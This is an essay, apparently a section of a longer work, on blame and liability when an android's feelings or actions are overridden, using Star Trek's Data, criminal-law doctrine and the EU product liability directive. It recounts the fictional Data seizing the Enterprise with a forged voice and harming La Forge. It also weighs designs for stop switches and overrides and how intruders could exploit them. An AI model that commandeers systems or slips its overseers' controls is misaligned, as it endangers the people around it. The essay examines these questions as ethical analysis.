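Luck makes tracing more difficult. Suppose two androids keep identical chips and take the same precautions, but a hacker attacks only one, which then injures somebody. Nyholm describes an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that it would be unfair to single out the unlucky owner of a self-driving car, because every owner takes the same risk. They propose a tax or compulsory insurance that all owners pay. This is a good way to pay for injuries, but it doesn't settle whom to blame. It seems fairest to blame the androids equally for keeping their chips, although most people blame a drowsy driver more if he kills somebody than if he gets home safely.

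When La Forge talked Data out of destroying the emotion chip after "Descent", Data knew that he had enjoyed killing a Borg and had nearly killed his friend. But Lore and the captured Borg had been stirring up his feelings, so his behavior was poor evidence of what the chip would do under his own control. The chip also couldn't make him do anything while it was in storage, so it was reasonable to keep it as long as he put it where nobody could steal it again.

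Installing the chip in *Generations* was riskier. Data made this decision before he had any feelings to distort it, and he had good reason to expect that strong feelings might overwhelm him. He could have stayed off duty until he knew how the chip affected him. To the extent that he neglected to do this, he bears some responsibility for endangering La Forge, even if he couldn't control himself at the time. Once the chip had fused with his neural net, he could no longer choose to remove it, so we could blame him only for neglecting other precautions. La Forge shares responsibility for the decision to keep the chip, but that doesn't reduce Data's responsibility for how he used it.

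### A takeover in criminal law

Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person isn't guilty of an offence unless his conduct includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something he was physically able to do. The section lists four things that don't count as voluntary acts:

- reflexes and convulsions;
- movements during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion; and
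- any other movement that isn't "a product of the effort or determination of the actor".

The code defines a "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, so a court couldn't try Data under it as written. But we can ask what excuse a human in his position would have. If Soong's signal cut Data off from his own plans and values, the last item fits his takeover well. If the signal instead gave him an overwhelming desire to reach the planet, and he worked out how to get there himself, the forged voice and the force fields were products of his effort. The hypnosis clause might then be a better defense.

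That clause was controversial. It covers anything a person does during hypnosis, even something he would have done without being hypnotised, as Orne and Evans's pretenders did. It may therefore excuse people whose judgement nobody had overridden.

Criminal law can still hold the trigger-holder responsible when the person whose body carried out the crime is innocent. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a section of a law book, explains that someone who uses an innocent instrument to commit a crime is guilty of it. The Hawaii State Legislature's version applies to someone who has the state of mind the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Behavior of another* (2018) defines an innocent person as one who isn't guilty because of duress, legal incapacity or exemption, or because he didn't know the conduct was criminal.

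Soong's guilt would depend on his state of mind. Suppose it is a crime to divert a starship. If he wanted Data to take the *Enterprise*, or knew that Data was practically certain to do so, he would be responsible for that crime as though he had committed it himself. He didn't intend to endanger the sick boy, but if he realised that summoning an officer might put somebody's life at risk, and went ahead without a good reason, he was reckless. If the risk never occurred to him but should have, he was negligent.

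The signal also brought Lore, whom Soong didn't expect. Under the code's rule on causation, a reckless person is liable for harm outside the risk he knew about only if it is similar in kind to the harm he risked and not "too remote or accidental". Convicting Soong of what happened in "Descent" would be hard to justify.

### A drugged intention

Courts are much less willing to excuse a person whose motives somebody else has altered. In 1992, a court in Lewes, England, convicted Barry Kingston of indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. His co-defendant, Penn, had set up the situation to blackmail Kingston. Kingston said that Penn had secretly drugged him as well, that he wouldn't otherwise have done it, and that he remembered nothing.

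The judge told the jury to acquit Kingston if the drugs meant that he had not, or might not have, intended the assault, but to convict him if he had intended it, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". They convicted him by ten votes to two, and he received five years in prison, according to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997).

The Court of Appeal overturned Kingston's conviction in 1993. It reasoned that a man isn't at fault if somebody secretly drugged him and the drug made him lose his self-control and form an intention he wouldn't otherwise have formed. In July 1994 the House of Lords, then England's highest court, unanimously disagreed. Tan (1994) reports in *Law Report* that Lord Mustill admitted Kingston's argument had an "instinctive attraction", but said that criminal intent concerns what a person meant to do, not whether he deserved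 moral blame for meaning to do it.

The Lords could have created a new defence, but Lord Mustill saw several problems with one. English law didn't excuse people who gave in to an irresistible impulse that came entirely from within, although the impulse might be no more their fault than a drug's effect. Courts would need evidence about each defendant's personality and the effects of many drugs, and some defendants would invent stories about spiked drinks. He thought judges could deal with such cases better through sentencing. The Court of Appeal let the conviction stand in 1995. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales applies the same rule to people whose drinks were spiked.

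If English law treated Data as a person and Lore's signal as a drug, Data would have a complete defence for the takeover in "Brothers" but probably not for starting the experiment on La Forge. He intended to perform it, and an altered motive would only reduce his sentence. The *Model Penal Code* has a broader defence for a person who didn't cause his own intoxication, if the intoxication left him without "substantial capacity" to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to obey the law. Data could argue that he lacked that capacity without his ethical program. The code's rule covers only substances that enter the body, though, so a court would have to extend it to a carrier wave.

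Kingston's case also differs morally from Data's. Kingston's lawyers claimed only that the drug had weakened his control over a desire he already had, whereas Data had no settled wish to harm La Forge. The rule in *Kingston* treats the two cases alike because Kingston and Data each formed the intention that the crime requires.

The rule is a poor guide to how much we should blame an android, because Lord Mustill was deciding what makes a person guilty of a crime and left moral differences to be dealt with in sentencing. Some of his practical worries would be smaller if the android's chip kept a record that nobody could alter, because a court could then see when somebody had changed the android's feelings. His comparison with internal impulses is harder to answer, because an impulse that nobody planted can reduce blame too, as the schoolteacher's tumour probably did.

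### Paying for the harm

Someone the android injures may care more about her hospital bill than about who deserves blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out when a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product, even if nobody was careless. It treats software as a product and developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

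The directive's rules fit an override well. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and any ability it has to keep learning. A manufacturer is still liable for a defect that arose after the sale if it came from software, or from missing safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates to an android's chip keeps that control. If an intruder exploits a defect, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

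The guest whose necklace was stolen might still get nothing under these rules. They cover death, injury, damaged or destroyed property and the loss of personal data, and a stolen necklace may be undamaged. She would then have to rely on other national laws, as would anyone suing a trigger-holder who had no part in making or supplying the android.

The directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. The old rules cover only products marketed before 9 December, so without the correction neither set of rules would have covered products marketed on that day. Many commentaries still give the original date.

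Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some were slow. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that Germany had made significant progress while Spain was at an early stage. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but hadn't published draft legislation by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that in the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar proposal to treat software as a product.

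The EU also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it before it became law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

None of this would compensate the android, even if a burglar used the chip to ruin its life. Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and they can't claim for damage to the defective product itself, which here would be the android.

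### Whether installing an override wrongs the android

Chomanski's objection to artificial servants suggests that a maker can do something wrong even if the android never suffers for it. He imagines artificial people with human-level intelligence and a desire to serve that is about as strong as a human's desire for food. They can reflect on this desire and sometimes resist it. He grants that society might be better off with them.

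Chomanski still thinks making the servants is wrong because it is *manipulative*. He takes this idea from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who describes a manipulative person as too ready to arrange things so that others do what he wants. The programmers limit the servants' options and ignore their ability to decide what to do with their lives. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative even to build a servant with an 80% chance of choosing to serve, though he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary.

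Maciej Musiał extends the argument to artificial workers who could change employers, resign and develop interests of their own. Their designers are less manipulative than the makers of servants, but still choose what the workers will want without reasoning with them. Parents can explain and persuade as a child grows up, whereas a designer installs a desire. Musiał thinks designers could avoid this by giving artificial people no initial desires, or random ones, and leaving them able to change. A random choice might include a desire to hurt others, and excluding that desire would also be slightly manipulative, though he accepts that preventing serious harm may justify it.

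Musiał's comparison with parents has a weakness. A designer can't reason with somebody who doesn't exist yet, so it is odd to accuse the designer of ignoring that person's reasoning. And if manipulation includes refusing to build in cruelty, it can't always be a very serious wrong. But both replies are much weaker for an override in an android that already exists, because the maker could ask the android what it wants, and the override lets him change its feelings instead of persuading it.

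Other philosophers disagree about whether designing servants to be willing wrongs them. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that it violates their autonomy. Steve Petersen thinks it could be permissible to design people to serve, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a discussion of his view. In a later paper, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…*, Chomanski says the wrong isn't a sufficient reason to make the practice a crime.

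An override can wrong an android even on Petersen's view. A servant who enjoys the work at least acts on her own desires, but a recall circuit may force her to abandon whatever she cares about. Even if no one ever uses the override, she depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the trigger, and Pettit objects to that kind of dependence.

### The case for a safeguard

There is also a good case for some overrides. An android may be much stronger than the people around it, and it may not notice if its reasoning fails, just as the schoolteacher with the tumour didn't know why his behaviour had changed. If the crew had been able to stop Data in "Brothers", they could have taken the boy straight to the starbase. Nyholm thinks people must be able to control self-driving cars and military robots, or at least stop them. He is writing about machines that aren't persons, but a person can also be too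 dangerous to leave in sole control of a ship.

But a safeguard can create the danger it was meant to prevent. The events of "Brothers" happened because Data had a recall circuit, and every new way of controlling him gives an intruder something else to attack. We also don't put stop switches in unusually strong humans. A maker who wants one in an android needs evidence that this android is dangerous or that others with the same design have failed, not just that it is made of metal.

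Four conditions would make an override easier to justify, though each can fail without the others.

*Disclosure* means telling the android what the device does, who can use it and how to detect its use. Data couldn't warn anyone about the recall circuit because Soong had never told him about it. People who depend on the android need to know too. But a device that lets a maker make an android love him is terrible even if he discloses it.

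*Consent* is impossible before the android exists, so for a built-in override the maker has to ask later, while the device is off, and remove it if the android refuses. Even then, an android that Soong had designed to want whatever he wants would agree, so its agreement would be very weak evidence of consent. The android should also be able to change its mind and have the device removed, which Data couldn't do once his chip had fused.

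If an override is meant for *a limited purpose*, its hardware should restrict it to that purpose, because a promise to use a powerful device sparingly is easy to break. A switch that can only freeze an android's limbs for five minutes can't make it steal a ship. Soong only wanted Data to visit him, but his signal put no limit on how Data got there.

*Independent control* means that neither the maker nor the android's employer can use the device alone. Two people with no stake in the android's work might have to approve each use, and a record of each use would let the android challenge their decisions afterwards. This protects the android from a selfish master, but two impartial officials could still do it great harm if the device changed the android's values.

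If Data freely accepts a stop switch that meets all four conditions, installing it probably wouldn't wrong him, since it would carry out his own decision about how to protect his friends. If he refuses, installing it anyway would be a form of restraint, and Starfleet would have to justify it as it would justify confining a human officer, with evidence of danger, a hearing and a date for review. A less drastic option might be to leave his body as it is and give the helm to somebody else.
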